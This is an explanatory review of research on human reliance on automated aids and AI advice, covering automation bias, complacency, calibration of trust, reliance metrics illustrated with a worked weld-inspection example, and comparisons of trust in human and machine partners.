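Researchers can therefore identify an intent error with confidence only when the goal is fixed and the person accepts it, as on a bomb-disposal team or in an experiment that pays participants only for accuracy. In such an experiment, the payment also has to matter more to participants than anything else they care about, and a few cafeteria coupons may not be enough.

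### Automation bias

In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 were descending through a valley towards Cali, Colombia, when they entered part of the code for a navigational beacon near the city. The flight computer listed matching beacons, and the crew selected the first, which was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá under the computer's control and crashed into a mountain. The crew do not seem to have compared the computer's suggestion with anything else.

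Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka measured both in a report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always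 accurate.

Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number that students handled correctly. The 6.0 is calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
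| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They still did better overall than students without it. But someone who only followed the aid's instructions would have handled 88 events correctly, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's own performance.

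On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it gave the right instruction 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the gauges were always right. An appraisal error therefore cannot easily explain why they followed instructions that the gauges contradicted. They may not have looked at the gauges at all, in which case the failure is closer to a recognition error, since they never faced a choice between the aid and the gauges. Only six of the 94 instructions were wrong, so a student would have had to check about 16 to find one error, while also using a joystick.

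Some students also seem to have felt that watching the gauges had become the aid's job. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of .66) and missed more unannounced events (.44). Dzindolet and colleagues compare this to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. But Skitka asked about responsibility after the flights, so some students may have answered as they did to explain errors they had noticed.

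If loafing is the cause, adding a colleague may not help. In a second experiment, Skitka compared individuals with two-person crews among 144 students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must verify every instruction all failed to reduce errors of either kind. Only explaining the two kinds of error helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, against 3.8 after the ordinary training. They missed as many unannounced events as before, perhaps because no instruction appeared to remind them to check.

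### Complacency

Operators can also stop watching automation that runs by itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to notice any malfunctions it missed. For some, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share alternated between the two every ten minutes.

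Dzindolet and colleagues report that, after about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected its failures much less often than people using automation with variable reliability. This was true at both constant levels. The result is surprising at the lower level, where the automation missed almost half of all malfunctions and operators had good reason to keep checking.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested in 1997 that everyone began with the same trust, and that the fluctuations made the group whose automation varied in reliability more sceptical. This does not explain why constant poor performance did not also make people more sceptical. Perhaps people notice a change in reliability more easily than a steady low level, particularly when they are busy and are not told how much they have missed.

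The effect depended on workload. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to be partly a decision about how to divide limited attention. An operator with two manual tasks has to neglect something, and neglecting the automated task can be sensible. To call this misuse, we need some idea of how often she should have checked the automation, and a count of missed failures isn't enough to establish that.

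### Over-use and under-use of AI advice

Researchers on AI advice usually write about over-reliance and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. These differ slightly from misuse and disuse. Someone who is right only 70% of the time makes a good decision by following a system that is 90% accurate, even when the system turns out to be wrong. By Raees and Papangelis's definition, she still over-relies in one case out of ten.

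*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results that, like those of the soldier experiments, can be read as showing mainly misuse or mainly disuse. The AI system was right in 75% of trials. People rejected 28% of its correct advice and accepted 61% of its wrong advice, which makes over-reliance look like the main problem. But because most of the advice was correct, rejecting correct advice caused more errors (20.8 per 100 trials) than accepting wrong advice (15.3). Participants made the right choice about the advice 63.9% of the time, and would have reached 75% by always accepting it. Showing them more detailed advice and explanations raised the share of right choices from 61.8% to 66.9%, because they followed the system more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors.

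The pooled data in *Beyond AI advice* show under-use more clearly. They cover more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the truth of news headlines. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of these and the person in about 13. People kept their wrong answer in about 14 of the 21, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in fewer than three of the 13. They ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements. They would have been right in about 21 if they had always accepted the AI's answer, and in about 13 if they never had.

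The researchers then simulated an arrangement in which people received no advice. When the first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had seen neither answer settled the disagreement. When the AI was correct, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had received its advice. The arrangement was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

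The gap between 71% and 34% fits Beck's finding that people are reluctant to give up their own work. But it probably exaggerates that reluctance, because a person whose answer differs from correct advice has already got the case wrong, while the second person starts with an ordinary chance of getting it right.

People can also stick with a wrong answer because another source agrees with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, they misled more than 10% of the teams that had been right, compared with 1.7% overall.

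Other recent experiments show heavy over-use. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. People could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, 36% of the answers were "I don't know" without the chatbot and 6% with it. In the second main experiment, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

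These people were probably making appraisal errors. In one condition, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% sure. With the chatbot, their confidence averaged 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were right only 17% of the time. The experimenters had engineered this mismatch, and people used to chatbots that usually answer correctly had some reason to expect better.

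This also explains much of the apparent conflict with *Beyond AI advice*. People have almost no opportunity to under-use an aid that is nearly always wrong, whereas the systems in the pooled data were right 77% of the time. Differences in the task also contribute, because people who have no idea what colour the uniform was have no answer of their own to defend, unlike a dermatologist who has just made a diagnosis.

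In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied a chatbot's accuracy on a set of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the output with minimal scrutiny. The 15-point drop is good evidence of harm because, unlike the conditional error rates, it is measured against how people do unaided. The name is more doubtful, because people who considered the answer carefully and found it convincing would produce the same figures.

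Feedback reduced disuse in one of the soldier experiments, but neither money nor feedback has eliminated over-use. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that higher rewards would make people work harder and depend less on automation. In line with this, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people consulted the chatbot on 4.9 of six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it was not. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% scored by people with neither a chatbot nor money at stake. Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they had done, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate.

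## Measuring whether use is calibrated

To say that someone misuses or disuses a machine, a researcher needs a standard for how that person should use it. The standard depends on how often the machine is right, how often the person is right, and whether the person can tell which of them to believe. For example, an imaginary inspector, Nora, judges whether each of 100 welds is sound or cracked. She gives a first answer, sees an automated aid's answer, and then gives a final one.

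| Who was right at first | Welds | What Nora does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | Keeps her answer | 58 |
| Only the aid | 22 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only Nora | 12 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Out of 100 welds, Nora would have got 70 right alone, and the aid would have got 80 right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 92 right, since both were wrong about the other eight. Nora got 79 right with the aid, nine more than she would have alone and one fewer than the aid would have.

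### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, though many later researchers call the latter "undertrust."

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose Nora tries three versions of the aid, which judge 60%, 80% and 95% of welds correctly, and rates her trust in them at 75, 78 and 80 out of 100. Her resolution is poor, because a difference of 35 points in accuracy changes her trust by only five. A colleague who rates the same three at 40, 60 and 75 has good resolution but poor calibration, since his ratings are always 20 points too low.

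Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part or aspect of the machine. If the aid finds surface cracks easily but often misses buried ones, an inspector with high functional specificity trusts it only with surface cracks. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the machine over time. If the aid does worse whenever its lamp dims, an inspector with high temporal specificity trusts it less at those moments and more again afterwards.

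People often fall short on both resolution and specificity. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. People generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they trusted poor systems too much and good systems too little, as Nora does with her three versions. In another study, one inaccurate aid made people check similar but independent aids more often and trust them less.

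### Why matching the machine's reliability is a mistake

Following an aid 80% of the time because it is right 80% of the time is a poor standard for calibrated use, because it usually lowers accuracy. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. Suppose a lamp shines red on 70% of trials and green on the rest, in random order. Someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time. Someone who predicts red on 70% of trials and green on 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

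The same applies to Nora if she can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. She would get 80 welds right by always following it. If she followed it on a random 80% of welds and used her own answer on the rest, she would get 78 right (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70), because each time she uses her own answer, her chance of being right drops from 80% to 70%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain when this rule applies. If the aid's errors are random, so that nothing distinguishes them from its correct answers, a person who wants to be accurate should always follow the aid if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. If the errors are systematic, as with buried cracks, she may be able to recognise some of them and do better than either she or the aid would alone. Perfectly calibrated trust therefore does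 not determine how often she should use the aid. For example, an inspector who knows that the aid is right 80% of the time, but cannot spot its errors, should always follow it if she is right 70% of the time and never follow it if she is right 85% of the time.

Real people may make a related mistake. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports two experiments in which people judged from a numerical reading whether a signal was present, with help from an imperfect aid. The researchers compared several accounts of how people use the aid. In one, people lower the amount of evidence they require for the answer the aid favours, but by too little. In another, they defer to the aid completely on some trials and ignore it on others. A mixture of the two fitted the data best. Deferring on some trials resembles probability matching, although people need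 not defer exactly as often as the aid is right.

### The gap between trust and reliability

The most direct score of calibration compares a trust rating with the machine's record:

gap = trust rating (0 to 100) − percentage of answers the machine gets right

If Nora rates her trust at 70, her gap is −10, which indicates distrust. Averaging gaps across people can hide errors in both directions. If half of a group is 20 points too high and the other half is 20 points too low, the average gap is zero, but the average absolute gap is 20.

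The formula assumes that a trust rating of 70 corresponds to an expectation of 70% accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. Trust ratings averaged 70 and accuracy estimates 72, and the two correlated at .87, so people seem to have used the trust scale much as they would a scale of expected accuracy. This makes the subtraction more reasonable, but it also suggests that the score measures a belief about accuracy more than the attitude Lee and See define.

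The researchers compared the ratings with several benchmarks, including the share of correct predictions and the share of melanomas the system caught. A rating can match one benchmark but not another. If Nora's aid catches only 60% of cracked welds, a trust rating of 80 matches its overall accuracy but is too high for someone who mainly cares about cracks.

Ventura and colleagues gave different participants different sets of 15 lesions. The set explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings but about 31% of the variation in how far those ratings were from the benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the 6% is better evidence of what participants noticed, because the benchmark changes from one set to another, so the distance would depend on the set even if everyone rated every prediction at 70.

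Most studies don't calculate the gap between trust and reliability. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers most commonly test whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Nora would pass this test with her ratings of 75, 78 and 80, although she overtrusts the worst aid by 15 points and undertrusts the best by 15. Other researchers correlate trust with reliability. The ratings of Nora's colleague would have a correlation of 1, although they are all 20 points too low.

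Eighteen of the 96 papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate images to an aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate, so they counted delegating 18 as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. This method sets a definite standard for how much people should rely on the aid, but not for how much they should trust it.

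A trust rating alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how well the system works. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, had 938 people watch short videos about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments, and fill in a trust questionnaire. They proposed ranges for interpreting the scores, in which moderate to high trust is desirable and complete trust may be too much. They advise interpreting the ranges in context, but they did not test how well either system worked, so the scores can't show whether moderate trust was too high or complete trust was justified.

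### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Scores based on decisions avoid the problem of interpreting a rating. The oldest ones are the conditional rates from the previous section:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Nora's final answer matches the aid's on 14 of the 20 welds that the aid gets wrong, so her over-reliance is 70%. She rejects 7 of its 80 correct answers, so her under-reliance is about 9%. The aid misled her on only six of the 14 welds, so her over-reliance is less serious than the 70% suggests. On the other eight, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

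Raees and Papangelis's alternative formulas count only answers that changed for the worse as over-reliance and only answers that stayed wrong despite good advice as under-reliance, and divide each count by the number of initial disagreements. Nora's over-reliance is then 6 of 34 (18%) and her under-reliance 7 of 34 (21%). Depending on the formula, her over-reliance in the same 100 decisions is either far higher than her under-reliance or slightly lower.

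To avoid counting agreements as reliance, Schemmer and colleagues use two scores:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the aid was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer / cases where only the person was right

Nora scores 15/22 = .68 and 6/12 = .50. Both would be 1 if she always chose the better answer. Reporting only one would be misleading, because someone who always follows the aid scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The two scores do not determine her final accuracy, which also depends on how many cases of each kind there are.

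In a 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the traditional view, which is based only on whether people's final answers followed correct advice and departed from wrong advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table applies each view to Nora's welds.

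| Case | Welds | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer kept | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Only the aid right, Nora switches | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Only the aid right, Nora holds firm | 7 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
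| Only Nora right, she holds firm | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Only Nora right, she switches | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Both wrong, answer kept | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Under the dominance view, the 15 good switches count as "over-reliance", even though they improved Nora's work. The appropriateness view is the most useful for studying how people respond to advice, but it leaves out cases where the aid agrees with the person, which can also affect a decision. If the aid agrees with the inspector's wrong answer, the inspector may stop looking for the crack.

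Schemmer and colleagues add that reliance is appropriate only if the person and the aid together do better than either alone. Nora fails this test because her 79 is less than the aid's 80. Schemmer and colleagues chose this as one possible objective, and note that appropriateness could also depend on ethical or legal requirements.

### Telling good advice from bad

Nora switched her answer in 21 of the 34 disagreements. If she had chosen those 21 at random, she would on average have switched in 13.6 of the 22 cases where the aid was right and kept her answer in 4.6 of the 12 where she was right, for a total of about 76 welds judged correctly. She got 79, so her choices about when to switch gained her about three correct answers.

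Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this skill from a general readiness to switch. In each disagreement, Nora forms an impression of how likely the aid is to be right, and switches if the impression passes a threshold. Her hit rate is the share of correct advice she switches to (.68), and her false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice she switches to (.50). The two scores are:

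sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Nora's sensitivity is 0.47 − 0 = 0.47, and her bias is −0.24. A negative bias means she leans towards switching. Given one disagreement where the aid was right and one where she was right, Nora would tell which was which about 63% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.47.

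Changing her threshold alone would help very little. With the best threshold for her sensitivity, she would switch in about 31 of the 34 disagreements and get just over 80 welds right. If her sensitivity were 1.5, she would get about 85 right with the best threshold. To do much better than the aid, she needs to get better at recognising its errors.

The same calculation gives a different picture of the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. All saw an AI system's verdict, and half also saw the words that influenced it. The table shows their scores converted into switching rates.

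| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 30% | 39% |
| Switched when only the person was right | 28% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people who saw only the verdict could identify wrong advice. But these people also kept their own answer against 70% of the correct advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart and were reluctant to switch either way. The highlighted words may have helped a little. The rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant, and the fall in relative self-reliance was well within the margin of error. The sensitivities are rough because they come from group averages.

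### Separating wrong reliance from poor discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the traditional definitions can contradict each other. A person who does better with an aid than alone, but worse than the aid by itself, seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she relies on it too much. Nora's 79 and her 70% over-reliance are an example.

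Their solution measures reliance only when the person and the aid disagree, and compares four scores:

- The baseline is what someone would get by always choosing the better source. For Nora, this is 80.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information to choose between the two answers in each case. If that information always showed who was right, this would be 92.
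- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible with the person's own rate of switching. If Nora's 21 switches had all been in cases where the aid was right, she would have got 91 (58 + 21 + 12).
- The actual score is 79.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual score then has two parts, each as a share of what the ideal decision-maker gains over the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

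discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Nora's reliance loss is 1/12, or .08, and her discrimination loss is 12/12, or 1.00. The total is more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. She switched almost as often as the ideal decision-maker (21 times versus 22), but in the wrong cases. Raising or lowering her overall trust in the aid would not correct this.

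The benchmark depends on what Nora could have known. Suppose the only clue is whether the aid reports high or low confidence:

| Disagreements | Aid right | Nora right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with high confidence | 17 | 3 |
| 14 with low confidence | 5 | 9 |

The ideal decision-maker now switches when confidence is high, keeps the initial judgment when it is low, and scores 84. Nora's discrimination loss is still large, at about 1.2 (4.7 welds divided by a possible 4), but a perfect score was never possible. In real experiments, each case may have a unique combination of features, so researchers can't count how often the aid is right for that combination. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions. One treats the observed outcomes as fully predictable, which gives an upper limit like the 92, and the other groups similar cases together, which gives a lower limit.

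Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations had helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. Guo's team mainly used the upper limit, which could exaggerate this loss, though they report reaching the same conclusions with the grouped cases.

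In an earlier hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Such an experiment cannot show whether people and machines can complement each other, no matter how participants behave.

### Baselines, error rates and costs

Most of these scores require the person's unaided answer. Without Nora's first answers, a researcher would know only that her final answers matched the aid's on 73 of its 80 correct answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. A control group working without the aid would give only an average for other inspectors.

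Experimenters choose how often the aid errs, and that choice can determine what counts as good use. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that was 86% accurate, but they selected 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. They did this because at 86% accuracy the system would have made only about two errors in 16 reviews, too few to measure relative self-reliance. Even with eight errors, each score was based on only about four cases per participant, so a single decision could change it by about 25 percentage points.

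The selection of reviews also changed the best strategy. Unaided, participants were right about 55% of the time. If they couldn't recognise the system's errors, they should always have followed it if it was 86% accurate and never if it was 50% accurate. Schemmer and colleagues describe the low rate of switching as severe under-reliance, but on these reviews, ignoring the system would have worked better than always following it. Participants had no information about its accuracy beyond two training reviews, so it is hard to say what they should have believed. The problem is common in this field. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI.

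A count of right answers also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose that in all 34 disagreements, Nora says the weld is cracked and the aid says it is sound. Wrongly following the aid would put a cracked weld into service, while wrongly keeping her own answer would lead to a needless repair. Suppose also that the first error costs ten times as much as the second.

| Policy in the 34 disagreements | Cracked welds in service | Needless repairs | Cost |
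|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Nora's actual choices | 6 | 7 | 67 |
| Never follow the aid | 0 | 22 | 22 |

Nora should reject this aid's advice every time they disagree, even though it is right more often than she is. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not account for the consequences of errors. Guo and colleagues' framework does, because it can score decisions by their payoffs. It also shows when a deviation from the ideal rate of switching to the aid's advice is harmless. If Nora and the aid were both only guessing, for example, any rate would do equally well.

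### Whether interventions help

Researchers have tried to improve reliance by showing people the system's confidence, explaining its answers, training users and giving feedback. Raees and Papangelis report positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The successful methods included second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice. The methods with no clear effect included showing the AI's uncertainty and giving explanations based on examples or important features. Some of the negative effects came from circumstances, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the system, rather than from interventions.

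An intervention that reduces over-reliance may only have made people follow the advice less. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Suppose a warning makes Nora more sceptical, so that she switches to the aid's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where the aid is right and 4 of the 12 where she is right. She now switches wrongly four times instead of six, but she gets 77 welds right instead of 79, and her sensitivity has hardly changed.

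Explanations often make people follow advice more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of right choices about whether to follow the advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They had about the same effect on following advice whether the advice was right or wrong, so the gain is not evidence of better judgment. People who saw explanations overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, and people who did not overrode 40.0%, but the difference was not significant.

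*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, and the rise could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33%. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without AI explanations. If explanations mostly lower the threshold for switching to the AI's advice, they should help people who follow a good aid too little and harm people who follow a poor one too much. These two effects could cancel out when experiments are pooled.

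Telling people about a system's limits only sometimes improves calibration. Ventura and colleagues introduced their skin-lesion system in five ways. Some participants saw no examples, while others saw a confident prediction, an unconfident one or one of each. A final group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. Only this final group differed reliably from the group without examples in how closely its ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. For trust ratings, it did so in only three of six analyses. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which lesions were melanomas.

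When people get information about a system's reliability may matter more than how much they get. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada in which a cue appeared only if a participant ignored the system when it was likely to be right or relied on it when it was likely to be wrong. Participants who got these cues did better than those who saw the system's reliability continuously. Nora would see such a cue when she was about to reject a confident answer about a surface crack. To build it, designers would need good information about when the aid fails, which they may not have.

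The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two papers on medicine, and few of the studies it covered recruited experts. Twenty of the 22 studies in the newer review used lay people or online workers. This evidence doesn't show how much these interventions would help a professional inspector who has used the same aid for a year.

### Decisions without a right answer

All these measures assume that somebody knows which answer was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended the goal of calibrated trust to decisions where this assumption fails. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An app correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the app's answer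 was justified, but that is little evidence that she decided well, because she might have done better to wait, turn back or call a more experienced hiker.

Benk and Sokol borrow from decision theory the distinction between small-world problems, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, and large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Nora's weld classification is a small-world problem. They argue that calibration requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a stable standard for judging it, and a fixed set of options and goals. Many real decisions have none of these. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis add that people can use part of a generative AI system's output and change the rest, so the choice is no longer just whether to accept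 it.

Benk and Sokol also distinguish choosing a path from deciding how to choose it. Following an app is a form of delegation, and the hiker could instead have followed a rule, such as never continuing in a storm. She also had to decide what mattered to her. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help with these higher-level decisions, and think that studies miss them by measuring only whether people accept a recommendation.

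Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that better mathematics would solve the problem, and single out the framework by Guo and colleagues. They argue that the framework works only once somebody has settled the goals and options, so it can't help with settling them, which is the hardest part of a large-world decision. This seems right as a limit on what the benchmark can measure, but it isn't a reason to avoid using the benchmark for welds, luggage scans or warning lights. Benk and Sokol say they object only to calibration as a general-purpose goal.

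Calibration is also useful within larger decisions. The app's claim about which path is shorter has a correct answer, and the hiker needs to know how much to trust it. Her mistake was to treat advice about distance as advice about safety, which is a failure of functional specificity. Lee and See's terms therefore cover part of the problem, but not whether she should have asked about distance at all.

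For some decisions, the right answer becomes known only later, and researchers can then check a system's forecasts against what happened over many cases. That would not settle a disagreement about goals. The hardest objection for defenders of calibration is that the AI may change what people want. A hiker who wants a scenic route may come to want the quickest one because the app ranks paths only by time. She will then find its advice excellent, and comparing her trust with its accuracy will not show that the app changed her mind.

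## Human and machine partners with the same record

Lee and See's definition of trust applies to both people and machines, but people may not trust the two equally. Someone may trust a colleague more than a program simply because the colleague does better work. To rule this out, experimenters fix the partner's performance in advance, so that both partners succeed and fail equally often, and change only who the partner is or who participants think it is. If people judged partners only by results, they would trust both equally.

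### Two accounts of trust in machines

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people treat computers as social actors, responding to them much as they would to a person and sometimes attributing a personality or gender to them. If so, people should trust a machine and a person with the same record equally, and lose the same amount of trust in each after the same error.

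Madhavan and Wiegmann argued in a 2007 review that people expect humans to make mistakes and so forgive them more easily. Many people expect automation to be almost perfect, which researchers call the perfect automation schema, so a machine's error disappoints them more. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its answers, perhaps because they could benefit so much from them, and later found that it invented references.

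| | Before any error | After the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Equal trust in machine and human | Equal loss of trust |
| Perfect automation schema | More trust in the machine | Greater loss of trust in the machine |

After the same error, people can lose more trust in a machine than in a person without judging the machine more harshly, because they expected more of it. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 95% of the time and a person 75%, and holds each belief as strongly as if it came from nine earlier trials. By Bayes' rule, one error lowers the estimate for the machine by 9.5 points, to 85.5%, and the estimate for the person by 7.5 points, to 67.5%. To show that people judge machines more harshly, an experimenter would need to find a loss of trust too large for high expectations to explain.

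Initial expectations should also matter less as people gain experience. If both partners are right in 160 of 200 trials, people's estimates of their reliability will end up less than one point apart. A gap that persists when both partners have the same long record must have another cause.

### The average across experiments

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared responses to a machine partner, such as a robot or chatbot, with responses to a human partner who performed equally well. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means that responses to the machine were lower. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen response to a human is higher than a randomly chosen response to a machine,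 assuming that responses follow a bell curve.

| Response | Studies | Difference | 95% range | Chance that the human's is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 51% |
| Stated trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 53% |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 63% |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 60% |
| Responsibility for outcomes | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 64% |
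| Generous or helpful behaviour | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 68% |

People took risks with machines and relied on them about as much as they did with humans. In a Bayesian analysis, the data on behaviour were about 13 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. The ratio for stated trust was less than three, so people may still trust humans slightly more.

The near-zero average seems to support the idea that people treat computers as social actors, but it could also result if people trusted machines more than humans at first and less after errors. Zhou and colleagues did not compare studies in which the partner erred with studies in which it did not. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average may hide differences in both directions.

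The evidence is also old. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. In the studies they included, most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older kinds of machine learning or were secretly operated by a person. Most participants met their partner only once.

### What people expect before an error

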